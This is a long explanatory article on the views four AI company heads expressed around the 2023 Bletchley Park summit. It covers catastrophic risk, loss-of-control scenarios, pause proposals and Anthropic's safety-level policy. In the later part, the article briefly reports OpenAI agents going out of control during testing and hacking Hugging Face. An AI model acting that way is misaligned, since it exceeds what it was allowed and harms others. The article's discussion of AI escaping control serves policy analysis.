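# What Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman said at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

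## The summit, the four executives and the public record

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Delegates from 28 countries attended, along with researchers, campaigners and the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems. The company heads included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI. Most of the discussion was private, and only part of what the four men said there is public.

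### Why the UK called the summit

The summit dealt with *frontier AI*, the organisers' term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. GPT-4, the OpenAI model then available through ChatGPT, was the usual example. Because the definition depends on the best models available at the time, the systems that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer do.

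The summit's official purpose, set out in the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023*, was to consider the risks of AI, especially at the frontier, and to discuss how international action could reduce them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also wanted the UK to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", a phrase from the summer of 2023 repeated in LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit*. In June he agreed with President Joe Biden to host the meeting, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). A week before it opened, Sunak argued in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that governments had to understand the technology before they could write sensible laws for it.

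Formal preparations began in September, when Sunak's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, opened talks with other countries and several leading AI organisations, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also held a roundtable with civil society groups. The government had by then published five objectives, which it repeated in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It wanted a shared understanding of the risks and a process for international cooperation. It also wanted to settle what safety measures individual organisations should take, to find areas for joint research, and to show what safely developed AI could do for good.

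Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because they thought it favoured speculative future dangers over existing harms. The commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* had heard the same worry beforehand but found that the programme left plenty of room for present-day risks such as discrimination.

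### Two different days

Bletchley Park is a small venue, and the organisers wanted a focused meeting. In early October Clifford expected around 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023); the UK government afterwards put the number at about 150. The official guest list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 governments besides the host's, along with all four executives' companies, universities, charities and bodies such as the United Nations. Of the 40 industry organisations, 20 had their headquarters in the United States, by the count in UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list also included China, which Sunak had invited despite protests from some members of his own Conservative Party, according to Chan and Lawless (2023), in *Nations pledge to work together to contain ‘catastrophic’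 risks of artificial intelligence*.

According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), delegates heard opening remarks on the first day and then split into roundtables. Four covered risks: deliberate misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of human control, and AI's effects on society. Four more covered what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about those risks. The day closed with a panel on AI in education.

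The Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main diplomatic result, was issued the same day. Two weeks earlier, Sunak had been urging other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). The governments present, including those of the United States and China, agreed to work together against potentially catastrophic risks. They adopted a first common description of frontier AI and its dangers, promised to build a shared scientific understanding of both, and placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers of frontier systems. Chan and Lawless judged the text light on detail, and it did not propose a way to regulate AI development.

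A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed 28 governments as signatories of the Declaration, while DW's *AI* (2023) gave 29 signatories. The extra one appears to be the European Union. Companies did not sign, so the Declaration is not evidence of what Altman, Amodei, Hassabis or Suleyman believed.

On the second day Sunak convened a much smaller group, while Donelan met her foreign counterparts in parallel. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in Sunak's session as leaders representing ten countries and the European Union, and "industry leaders" from ten companies, again including all four executives' firms. China was absent. The selected governments had a particular agreement to conclude, and the session produced a joint statement on testing new models. On the first day, by contrast, the executives had been a few voices in a large mixed gathering that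 discussed risk in general.

### The four executives

Sunak had already met three of the four, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, on 24 May 2023. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and that the three executives promised to work with a new government taskforce. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which draws partly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunity to danger, and asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the article, he then invited them to the November summit and got each to agree to give his government access to new models before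 release.

The declaration, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, became public only on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either Sunak knew of it early or the people who spoke to TIME conflated two events. Neither account of the meeting mentions Suleyman or Inflection.

Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that had set off the wave of public interest in AI by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's board removed him on 17 November 2023, about two weeks after the summit and the day after he spoke at a meeting of Asia-Pacific business leaders, as Mollman reported in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (2023). He returned within a week, and The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023), dated 28 November, described him as the "recently restored"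 chief executive. By 12 December he had made his first appearance since his return, which Pringle covered in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t mind being humanity’s lightning rod* (2023). He still runs the company.

Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He was its chief executive at the time of the summit and still is. Six weeks before the summit, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy (RSP), written rules that link the dangerous abilities of its models to required safeguards. Amodei's speech at Bletchley was about this policy.

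Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which Hassabis has led since. Google DeepMind was the only one of the four companies with its headquarters in Britain, though its owner is American.

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. By 2023 he was chief executive of Inflection AI, a young Californian company that was far smaller than Google and made a conversational assistant called Pi. In March 2024 he moved to Microsoft to head a new division, Microsoft AI, and much of Inflection's staff went with him. He is the only one of the four who no longer works for the company he represented at the summit.

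All four companies published their safety policies on 27 October, a few days before the summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did the same, according to the UK government.

### What each man left on the record

No public document shows which sessions each man attended. The programme lists sessions without naming speakers, and the guest list names only organisations. DW listed Hassabis among those present, and *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) listed Altman. Suleyman described the first day's formal discussions to reporters during the summit, so he very probably sat in at least one of them. Amodei's speech was on the same subject as the fifth roundtable, which discussed how developers should scale up their models responsibly, but the published summary of that roundtable names only Donelan, who chaired it.

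The public record of the second day is slightly fuller. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a meeting between government representatives and "CEOs of leading AI companies". Together with the list of companies in Sunak's session, this makes it likely that all four executives attended, though neither document names any of them as present.

Of the four executives, Amodei left the best evidence of his views, because Anthropic published his speech with its reasoning and qualifications. However, a prepared speech shows only what he, as the head of a company, wanted an audience of ministers and experts to hear. It doesn't record how he answered them.

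Suleyman's remarks to reporters are also direct quotations from the summit, but they are short, and journalists chose which of them to print. Hassabis set out his views at greater length in interviews, mostly in the weeks before the summit. These are good evidence of the position he brought to Bletchley, but they can't show what he argued or conceded there.

Very little of what Altman said on site is public. His only words that the UK government published from the two days are a prepared statement in its announcement of the AI Safety Institute, a new state body for testing advanced models. He wrote that the institute was "poised to make important contributions" to the science of measuring risk, and that OpenAI looked forward to working with it. The same announcement has statements from the other three men. Amodei called government capacity to measure and monitor models "critical", Hassabis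 wanted a collective effort to develop robust tests, and Suleyman gave a single sentence of welcome. The government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* repeats the Hassabis and Amodei statements word for word. These statements are evidence that the four supported government testing in principle, but they are poor evidence of their views on anything contested, because companies write such endorsements to accompany a host's announcement.

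Altman spoke more freely elsewhere that autumn. The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* describes a talk he gave in Cambridge, where he also took questions from students, and on 7 November he appeared at a public event in San Francisco on the risks of AI. These remarks can be quoted and were made close to the time of the summit, but he was not addressing the governments at Bletchley and may have chosen his words differently for that audience.

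The chairs' summaries, the short official accounts of the closed sessions, are the weakest evidence for any one man's opinion. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes eight from the first day and three from ministerial roundtables on the second. They are a useful guide to what was discussed, but they identify only who chaired each session, not who spoke. One, for instance, raises the possibility of a pause in some frontier development. A minister, a professor or a campaigner might have proposed it, and an executive at the same table might have objected.

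### Suleyman on the closed sessions

Of the four, Suleyman gave the most informative public description of those sessions. He told reporters on 1 November that the informal networking was helping to build trust. Chan and Lawless quote him as saying that people in the formal discussions had made "very clear statements, and that's where you see significant disagreements". He described divisions between countries of the global north and south, and between countries more and less in favour of open source, which here means releasing a model so that anybody can use and modify it. He did not identify the countries, and the quoted remarks do not reveal his own position. He was speaking on the first day, so his remarks cannot be about Sunak's session on the second.

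The official summaries show that open-source models were discussed, but not that governments split over them. The UK government noted "a debate about open-source models" and a discussion of equity. The scientists' roundtable advised everyone to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", which suggests that some discussion had already been heated. No summary links a country to a position, and most of the points read as if everyone at the table agreed.

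Public remarks around the sessions partly support what Suleyman said. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for AI technologies to be available to the public "under open source terms". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most prominent researchers to warn about AI, said on the sidelines that this kind of openness was incompatible with security because anyone could adapt a released system for malicious use.

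Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and had a similar impression of the mood, but saw a different division among participants. He recalled a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" over how serious the dangers were in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some participants feared human extinction, others thought the risks fairly mild, and a middle group, including Martin, considered them varied and manageable. He named Meta's two representatives, Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg, as leading voices on the optimistic side. He did not assign Altman, Amodei, Hassabis or Suleyman to any of the three camps.

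## Catastrophic risk: what each executive warned of, and the charge of self-interest

Martin's three camps disagreed about how serious the dangers of AI were, but a person can fear one danger and doubt another. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as a biological attack made possible by AI. *Existential risk* is narrower and covers only the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An engineered disease that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive it.

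The cause of the harm matters too. In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, while in *loss of control*, the system pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. A developer can reduce misuse by restricting who uses a model and what it will answer, but those restrictions do much less if the model itself is the source of the danger.

All four executives had publicly acknowledged existential risk before the summit by signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. The statement calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. It gives no probability, date or cause, so a signature shows only that the signer thought the danger deserved serious attention.

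### What the summit's discussions concluded

According to the UK government summary of the roundtable on misuse, GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The danger would grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain.

The roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed to plan towards a goal over time, and could do little in the physical world. Future models would probably improve on all three. It was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human control, but there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. This conclusion is compatible with such a threat being very unlikely.

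The summary of a third roundtable, on AI's effects on society, describes known frontier AI as an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. It uses "existential" in a different sense from the statement, in the same set of documents, that current AI poses no existential risk to humanity.

Since the summaries name no speakers, these conclusions serve here only as a comparison for what each executive said in his own name.

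### Hassabis: a danger from the next few generations

Hassabis gave his fullest account in an October 2023 interview with The Guardian. According to the newspaper, the dangers he wanted governments to tackle included the misuse of AI to help make biological weapons and the loss of control over superintelligent systems, which could threaten humanity's existence.

Hassabis compared AI with climate change, where the world had taken too long to organise a response. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said. His comparison concerned the speed of international action, not the size or likelihood of the harm. It is imperfect because climate negotiators could point to warming that scientists had already measured, while Hassabis was asking governments to act on a danger that he thought had not yet arrived.

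He told the newspaper that current systems "aren't of risk", but that the next few generations might be, once they could plan and remember. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at or above human level, was still a long way off, although he said "we can see the path there". He was therefore a little less worried about existing models than the misuse roundtable was. His reasons for worrying about later models were close to those of the loss-of-control roundtable, which also cited planning.

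He gave no odds in the interview. He said he had signed the extinction statement to "give credibility" to the subject as a reasonable thing to discuss, which is a much weaker claim than predicting extinction. He was not a pessimist, since he was optimistic about what AI could do for medicine and science and wanted a "middle way" of managing it.

His forecasts have since become more urgent. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep safe. He again mentioned climate change, this time as evidence that countries were cooperating less. In January 2026 he put the chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade at 50%, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), a report on a discussion in Davos.

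By July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, thought AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He wrote that frontier models were already causing problems for cybersecurity, and that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. Beyond those, he saw the problem of controlling systems that act autonomously and improve themselves. He still recommended "cautious optimism", but warned that progress was moving faster than scientists' understanding of the technology.

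### Amodei: danger that arrives unannounced

Amodei began his speech at Bletchley by arguing that AI can surprise even the people who build it. He said that computing power drives progress, and that the amount available was growing eightfold a year, with growth unlikely to slow in the next few years. At that rate, it grows about 500-fold in three years. He argued that this makes the general improvement of models predictable, but that nobody can say when a model will acquire a particular skill, and some skills are dangerous, such as the ability to construct biological weapons. He concluded that threats which were still fairly limited would probably become very serious at some unknown point in the near future.

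Suleyman had made a similar estimate in a September interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit. He expected models 1,000 times larger within three years, or about tenfold growth a year. Their agreement only weakly supports Amodei's figure, because both men ran companies that were buying computing power as fast as they could, and a model's size is not quite the same as the computation used to train it. The summit's roundtable on unpredictable advances gave the third premise some support, concluding that future systems would very probably continue to surprise their creators.

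The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "near future". If nobody can predict when a skill will appear, it might appear next year or in twenty years. Amodei had to assume that the next few increases in computing power could produce dangerous skills. His evidence was that AI systems had gone from writing barely coherent sentences to passing medical exams within a few years, which made the assumption reasonable but did not prove it.

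Even if no one can predict when a dangerous skill will appear, a developer that tests a model often enough during training may notice the skill while it is still weak. Amodei went on to propose this kind of testing as part of the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's policy. However, testers find only the dangers they think to look for.

To show how unusual the problem was, Amodei asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car might suddenly gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost or supersonic speed. Engineers decide what a car will do, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. The real problem is in one way worse than the imaginary one, because a driver would notice a rocket boost immediately, while a model's ability can stay hidden until somebody asks the right question.

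The analogy exaggerates in other respects. A supersonic car endangers everybody near it, but a model that can explain how to make a pathogen harms nobody until a person with the materials and a laboratory follows the instructions. Developers also have some control over which capabilities a model has. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that they could remove weapons-related material from the training data and train models not to provide it.

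Most of the dangers Amodei described in his speech came from misuse. He expected AI systems that escape human control to become a concern only at a later stage, when misuse would also be more serious.

He gave no odds in the speech, but he had done so in July. "My guess is that things will go really well," he said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023), but he added that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. He placed existential risk at the far end of AI's exponential growth and advised people not to panic about it. CryptoRank's undated article *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* attributes to him an estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. CryptoRank is a cryptocurrency data site and a weak source for this, though the range is close to his July estimate.

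In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, a term Amodei said he hated. The three figures may not be comparable, even though they appear to rise, because things can go wrong, or even really badly, without human extinction.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He also rejected "doomerism", including the belief that disaster is inevitable, and criticised people who had demanded extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. At Davos that month, he expected AI to match Nobel laureates in several fields by 2026 or 2027, according to Digital Watch. By September 2026,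 he was calling the speed of development a "warning sign" and accusing the industry of lying about the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

### Suleyman: dangerous uses before dangerous models

Suleyman's remarks to reporters at Bletchley were about disagreements between countries, so his 80,000 Hours interview is a better guide to his view of the risks. In the interview, he insisted on distinguishing a model that is dangerous in itself from one that helps people with bad intentions. He thought the danger from misuse was close and the danger from models themselves was about a decade away.

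He was more definite about biological weapons than the misuse roundtable was. He said AI "clearly lowers the barrier to entry" because it could coach a person through the work, for instance by suggesting where to get equipment or what to do when an experiment failed. But much of this knowledge was already on the web, so he thought models should be judged by how much risk they added. He saw no material increase in catastrophic risk from Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download.

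His main concern was what he called the "proliferation of power". Much larger models could give small groups or even individuals abilities that only states had possessed. He considered this the primary threat to the stability of nation-states, but thought the opposite danger, authoritarian use of centralised power, was equally bad.

He saw no evidence in 2023 that AI was about to start improving itself beyond human control. His estimate of ten years was deliberately rough; he meant the medium term, which could as easily be eight years or twelve. Even so, he gave "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within that period. The threat might come sooner if models gained autonomy, especially the ability to set their own goals and act without human oversight, or became capable of recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites and retrains itself.

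Suleyman said Inflection was working on neither. The company planned to train a model up to 100 times larger than the leading ones within 18 months. He did not think that training run would be dangerous, because Inflection was building a personal assistant, not an autonomous agent. But his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that many people were already trying to turn language models into autonomous agents. If developers can add autonomy to a chatbot later, building a much more capable chatbot brings the dangerous kind of system closer.

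Suleyman also complained in 2023 that an "obsession with superintelligence" had distracted policymakers, and said that people who wanted to persuade them should talk about misuse. Two years later he warned about superintelligence himself. The Independent's *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman warns against 'uncontrollable' AI* quotes him telling BBC radio that a system that outperformed humans at every task "would almost certainly not be controllable".

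In September 2026, Suleyman warned that AI able to set its own goals, earn money and own assets would amount to a new species (The News International, *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival 'silicon species'*, 2026). He also argued that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, 2026). His division at Microsoft builds competing models, which is a reason to treat his criticism of Anthropic with caution.

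At the end of November he said that companies should not build AI they cannot align, or make reliably serve human intentions (The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026)). The danger he describes is largely the same as in 2023, a system that sets its own goals, but he now treats it as urgent.

### Altman: great power, unspecified harm

Altman's position is harder to determine. He had signed a statement about extinction, but in his public remarks around the summit he said little about how AI might cause it.

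In his Cambridge talk, Altman told students that AGI would probably require another breakthrough. The Decoder reported that he doubted a system trained to imitate human writing could discover new physics, which he considered a test of superintelligence. This suggests that he did not expect the most dangerous systems to come just from making existing models larger. He also said that "safety in theory is easy". The hard part was making a system both safe and useful to hundreds of millions of people, which developers could learn to do only "in contact with reality". This view is in tension with Amodei's argument, because if models acquire dangerous abilities unexpectedly, releasing them to the public is a risky way to find out.

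Altman told the Asia-Pacific business meeting on 16 November that existing AI tools were "not that powerful" and did not need heavy regulation. Mollman reported that Altman thought the world might want collective supervision once a model could do the work of a whole company, then a whole country, then the whole world. Altman said AI was going to become "really powerful and really scary", but he did not specify a particular harm, date or probability. His description of current tools fits the summit's finding on existential risk but leaves out its finding that those tools already gave attackers slight help.

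He has since become more specific about timing. In a keynote in India, he projected that early forms of superintelligence could appear within a few years and that data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. He acknowledged he could be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*.

Altman's tone was graver in September 2026, when he told Axios (2026) that models were starting to surpass people in many abilities, and described the situation as "sailing in unknown waters". A group of OpenAI's agents had recently gone out of control during testing and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident was a limited but real example of a danger that had been hypothetical in 2023. Altman said the case for caution rested on the overall speed of progress, not on that incident alone. He also didn't want to sound "too doomer", and thought AI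 had so far gone better than people expected.

### LeCun's accusation and Hassabis's reply

On the Sunday before the summit, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Hassabis, Altman and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", according to *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Chicago. He did not name Suleyman. LeCun argued that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, governments would regulate open-source AI out of existence and leave a small number of companies in control. He wrote that this would itself be a catastrophe. He also believed developers could make AI safe and keep it under control.

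This was an accusation of *regulatory capture*, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Hassabis denied it in an interview with CNBC on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. He said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and listed three kinds of risk: immediate harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling AGI. He thought the discussion had to start early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

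Hassabis's reply reasonably answers the charge of fearmongering. He showed that he was concerned about more than extinction, and he had described similar dangers to The Guardian before LeCun's attack. His reason for discussing a distant danger also does not depend on commercial advantage.

However, LeCun had also predicted what regulation would do, and sincere motives would not prove him wrong. Rules written purely for safety can still shut out small companies and open-source developers, and Hassabis did not explain in the interview how to prevent this. He even described misuse as a question of "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems", and LeCun feared that regulation would limit access.

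LeCun also had an interest, since Meta released its models openly and stood to lose from such limits. The executives' warnings could serve their companies and still be true. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academic researchers in the field, had signed the same extinction statement.

Suleyman had been franker about the problem in September, when he told 80,000 Hours that his call for limits on open-source models was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", because he had raised a lot of money for a company that might benefit. He still believed he was right, and hoped others would make the argument too. Altman told his audience in November that he did not want regulators to go after start-ups or open-source models, or to favour companies like OpenAI through regulatory capture. He admitted that this was hard to combine with warning that AI would need regulation later.

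Amodei in particular has continued to face this accusation. In 2025, during a dispute with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he denied wanting to control the industry. According to Fortune (2025), he attributed his sense of urgency about AI's benefits to his father's death in 2006 from an illness that became far more curable a few years later. His account is evidence about his motives, but it does not rebut LeCun's point about the effects of regulation.

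Amodei addressed those effects more directly in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic had supported policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage (Fortune, 2026). He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the technology itself, because models improve as developers spend more on them, which favours whoever has the most resources. He also argued that open models mostly shift power to the owners of chips and computing capacity. If he is right, a few companies could dominate AI with or without regulation, although badly designed rules could still make the concentration worse.

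A month later, critics suggested a different commercial motive. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said publicly that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%, and that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Some people dismissed this as "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A company might benefit from a reputation for building powerful technology, but admitting that it cannot control that technology seems unlikely to attract investors. Amodei had also given odds of 10% or 20% that AI would go wrong, more than three years before the share sale.

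## Pausing development: a general halt or a conditional stop

An AI developer concerned about catastrophic risk can stop work in two ways. A *pause* halts the development of more powerful models, whatever tests of a given model show. Under a *conditional stop*, the developer halts training or release only when a model shows a specified dangerous ability, and resumes once safeguards for that ability exist. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to resume under a pause, but on whoever suspects a danger under a conditional stop. None of the four executives called for an immediate pause in 2023, and Amodei presented a conditional stop at Bletchley.

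### The March 2023 letter

The best-known demand for a pause was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Bengio signed the letter, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

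In April Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, although he shared some of its concerns. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI was therefore doing roughly what the letter asked, but it had made no binding promise to continue.

Hassabis objected more strongly. He later explained that only the signatories would have stopped, but a useful pause needed the whole world, including China, to take part and someone to monitor it. He also thought a long pause could make matters worse. If developers stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a programmer at home might have the computing power of a data centre. The few leading companies, whose heads all knew each other, would then face many unknown competitors.

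This second argument works against a ten-year moratorium but not against the letter. At the rate Amodei gave at Bletchley, eightfold a year, available computing power grows about 2.8-fold in six months, which is far too little for a home computer to match a data centre. Hassabis's point about China is harder to answer. Anthony Aguirre, one of the letter's organisers, offered a partial reply in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). He argued that governments could slow companies down when they wanted to, since Chinese regulators already had to approve chatbots before their release. But a regulator can see a public release much more easily than a training run.

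In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thought studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable point about research, though he made it with hindsight, and the pause proposed in the letter was also meant to allow time for rules and oversight. Governments could have used that time. When Ian Hogarth took charge of Britain's AI taskforce in June 2023, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI.

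### The pause at Bletchley

Six months after the letter, no company had paused, and Aguirre was looking to the UK summit as a way of "slowing down" AI. According to the UK government summary of the summit's roundtable on loss of control, it might be suitable to consider greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". Researchers could then work on safety while people continued to benefit from existing AI.

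The proposal was more tentative than the letter's and covered only "some aspects" of development, which the summary does not specify. It was also conditional on compliance, so governments would have to be able to keep "bad actors" from getting round any such measure. Hassabis objected to the letter on similar grounds, though the summary names no speakers.

Suleyman did discuss a pause under his own name. The Guardian reported on 1 November that he would not rule one out and expected the question to need serious consideration within about five years. Two months earlier he had told 80,000 Hours that he saw no evidence yet of a need to slow down, which fits his rough ten-year estimate for dangers from the models themselves. The two statements are compatible, since a government might well want to consider a pause several years before it needed one.

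They were harder to reconcile with what his company was doing. Wiblin, his interviewer, reminded him that his new book recommended "buying time, slowing down", while Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Suleyman replied that commercial and geopolitical incentives would produce these models whether or not he took part. He said he would step back from autonomy and self-improvement when that became necessary, but he named no test for deciding when. In the same month he said he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation", according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023).

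### Anthropic's responsible scaling policy

Amodei's speech was more exact about when to stop. He argued that because nobody could predict when a model would gain a dangerous skill, developers needed to check for such skills often and decide in advance what to do if they found one. The Alignment Research Center, a small American non-profit, had first suggested policies of this kind, and Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one.

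The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms in laboratories. ASL-1 covers models with little or no risk, such as a program that only plays chess. Amodei placed the leading models of 2023 at ASL-2. They carried many present-day risks but could not yet contribute to a catastrophe in fields such as biology or chemistry. Anthropic promised to follow the best practices of the day for these models: published descriptions of each model, strong security, and *red-teaming*, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

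A model reaches ASL-3 when experts judge that it would be of practical use to someone planning a catastrophic attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with what they could already do without it. Anthropic then had to secure the model well enough that criminals and other non-state groups could not steal it and even a state would need considerable effort to do so. The released version also had to withhold the dangerous information every time, even when world experts in the field worked with AI engineers to extract it. Amodei admitted that this would take research breakthroughs.

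ASL-4 adds the danger of a system that escapes human control. Roughly speaking, a model would reach this level if it could act autonomously at a near-human level or had become the world's main source of a serious security threat such as bioweapons. Anthropic had not yet settled the safeguards, but promised to define the level rigorously by the time it reached ASL-3. Amodei thought the company would probably have to understand in detail what was happening inside the model and use that understanding to make an "affirmative case" that it was safe. This requirement would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as a pause does.

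### How the rule works in practice

The September 2023 policy required a test every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If effective compute grew eightfold a year, the rate Amodei gave, a fourfold increase would take eight months. The three-month rule would therefore require tests first, at three and six months, and effective compute would grow about 1.7-fold between tests.

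The fourfold rule matters more within a single large training run. If Anthropic trains a model with 16 times the effective compute of the last one it tested, the company has to test the new model a quarter of the way through the run, when it passes the fourfold mark, and again at the end.

Suppose the first of these tests shows the model giving expert-level help with a pathogen. Anthropic then cannot release the model or train a more powerful one. Its staff tighten security around the model, train it to refuse such requests, and build filters to catch any harmful answers it still gives. Experts then try to extract the information, and the company keeps working on the safeguards until the experts can no longer do so. Training can then resume.

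The rule sets no limit on how long a stop can last. It would be a minor delay if the safeguards needed a few weeks' work, but it could last for years if they needed a breakthrough. Anthropic would then in effect be pausing alone while its competitors carried on. Amodei intended this prospect to motivate his staff to prepare early, since missing a safety deadline would directly affect the company's ability to train models and ship products. He told the summit that he had spent 10% to 20% of his time on the policy for three months and had written several drafts from scratch.

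Anthropic was responsible for enforcing its own policy. The policy was a formal directive of the company's board, which was accountable to a trust whose members had no financial stake in Anthropic. An officer checked compliance, and Amodei promised that a procedure for whistleblowers would be in place before the company reached ASL-3. These arrangements made the policy harder to ignore, but Anthropic could still change it.

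### What the other three companies offered

When the companies published their safety policies on 27 October, only Anthropic had a finished system of this kind. OpenAI described a "risk-informed development policy" that it was still writing. It published this policy in December as its Preparedness Framework, which also set conditional stops. The framework graded dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

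In 2023, Google DeepMind relied on internal review and research into tests for dangerous abilities. It published its own set of thresholds, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. Inflection, which had about 40 employees, relied more on its choice of product. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Pi did not write code and the company did not let outside developers build on the model. Those choices reduced opportunities for misuse, but outsiders could not tell from them when Inflection would stop training a larger model.

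Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on responsible scaling thought that the companies were making significant progress but that their policies had to evolve further, in "months, not years". The official summary also records a continuing debate about how far developers should scale up capabilities.

### Replacement or postponement

That debate had already become heated among AI safety researchers in October. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the company's approach in an essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a call to pause has to specify what would allow work to resume, and that a responsible scaling policy (RSP) does this from the start. He also argued that a company is more willing to promise to stop if a danger arises in the future than to give up profitable work today, and that governments can later make the promise compulsory.

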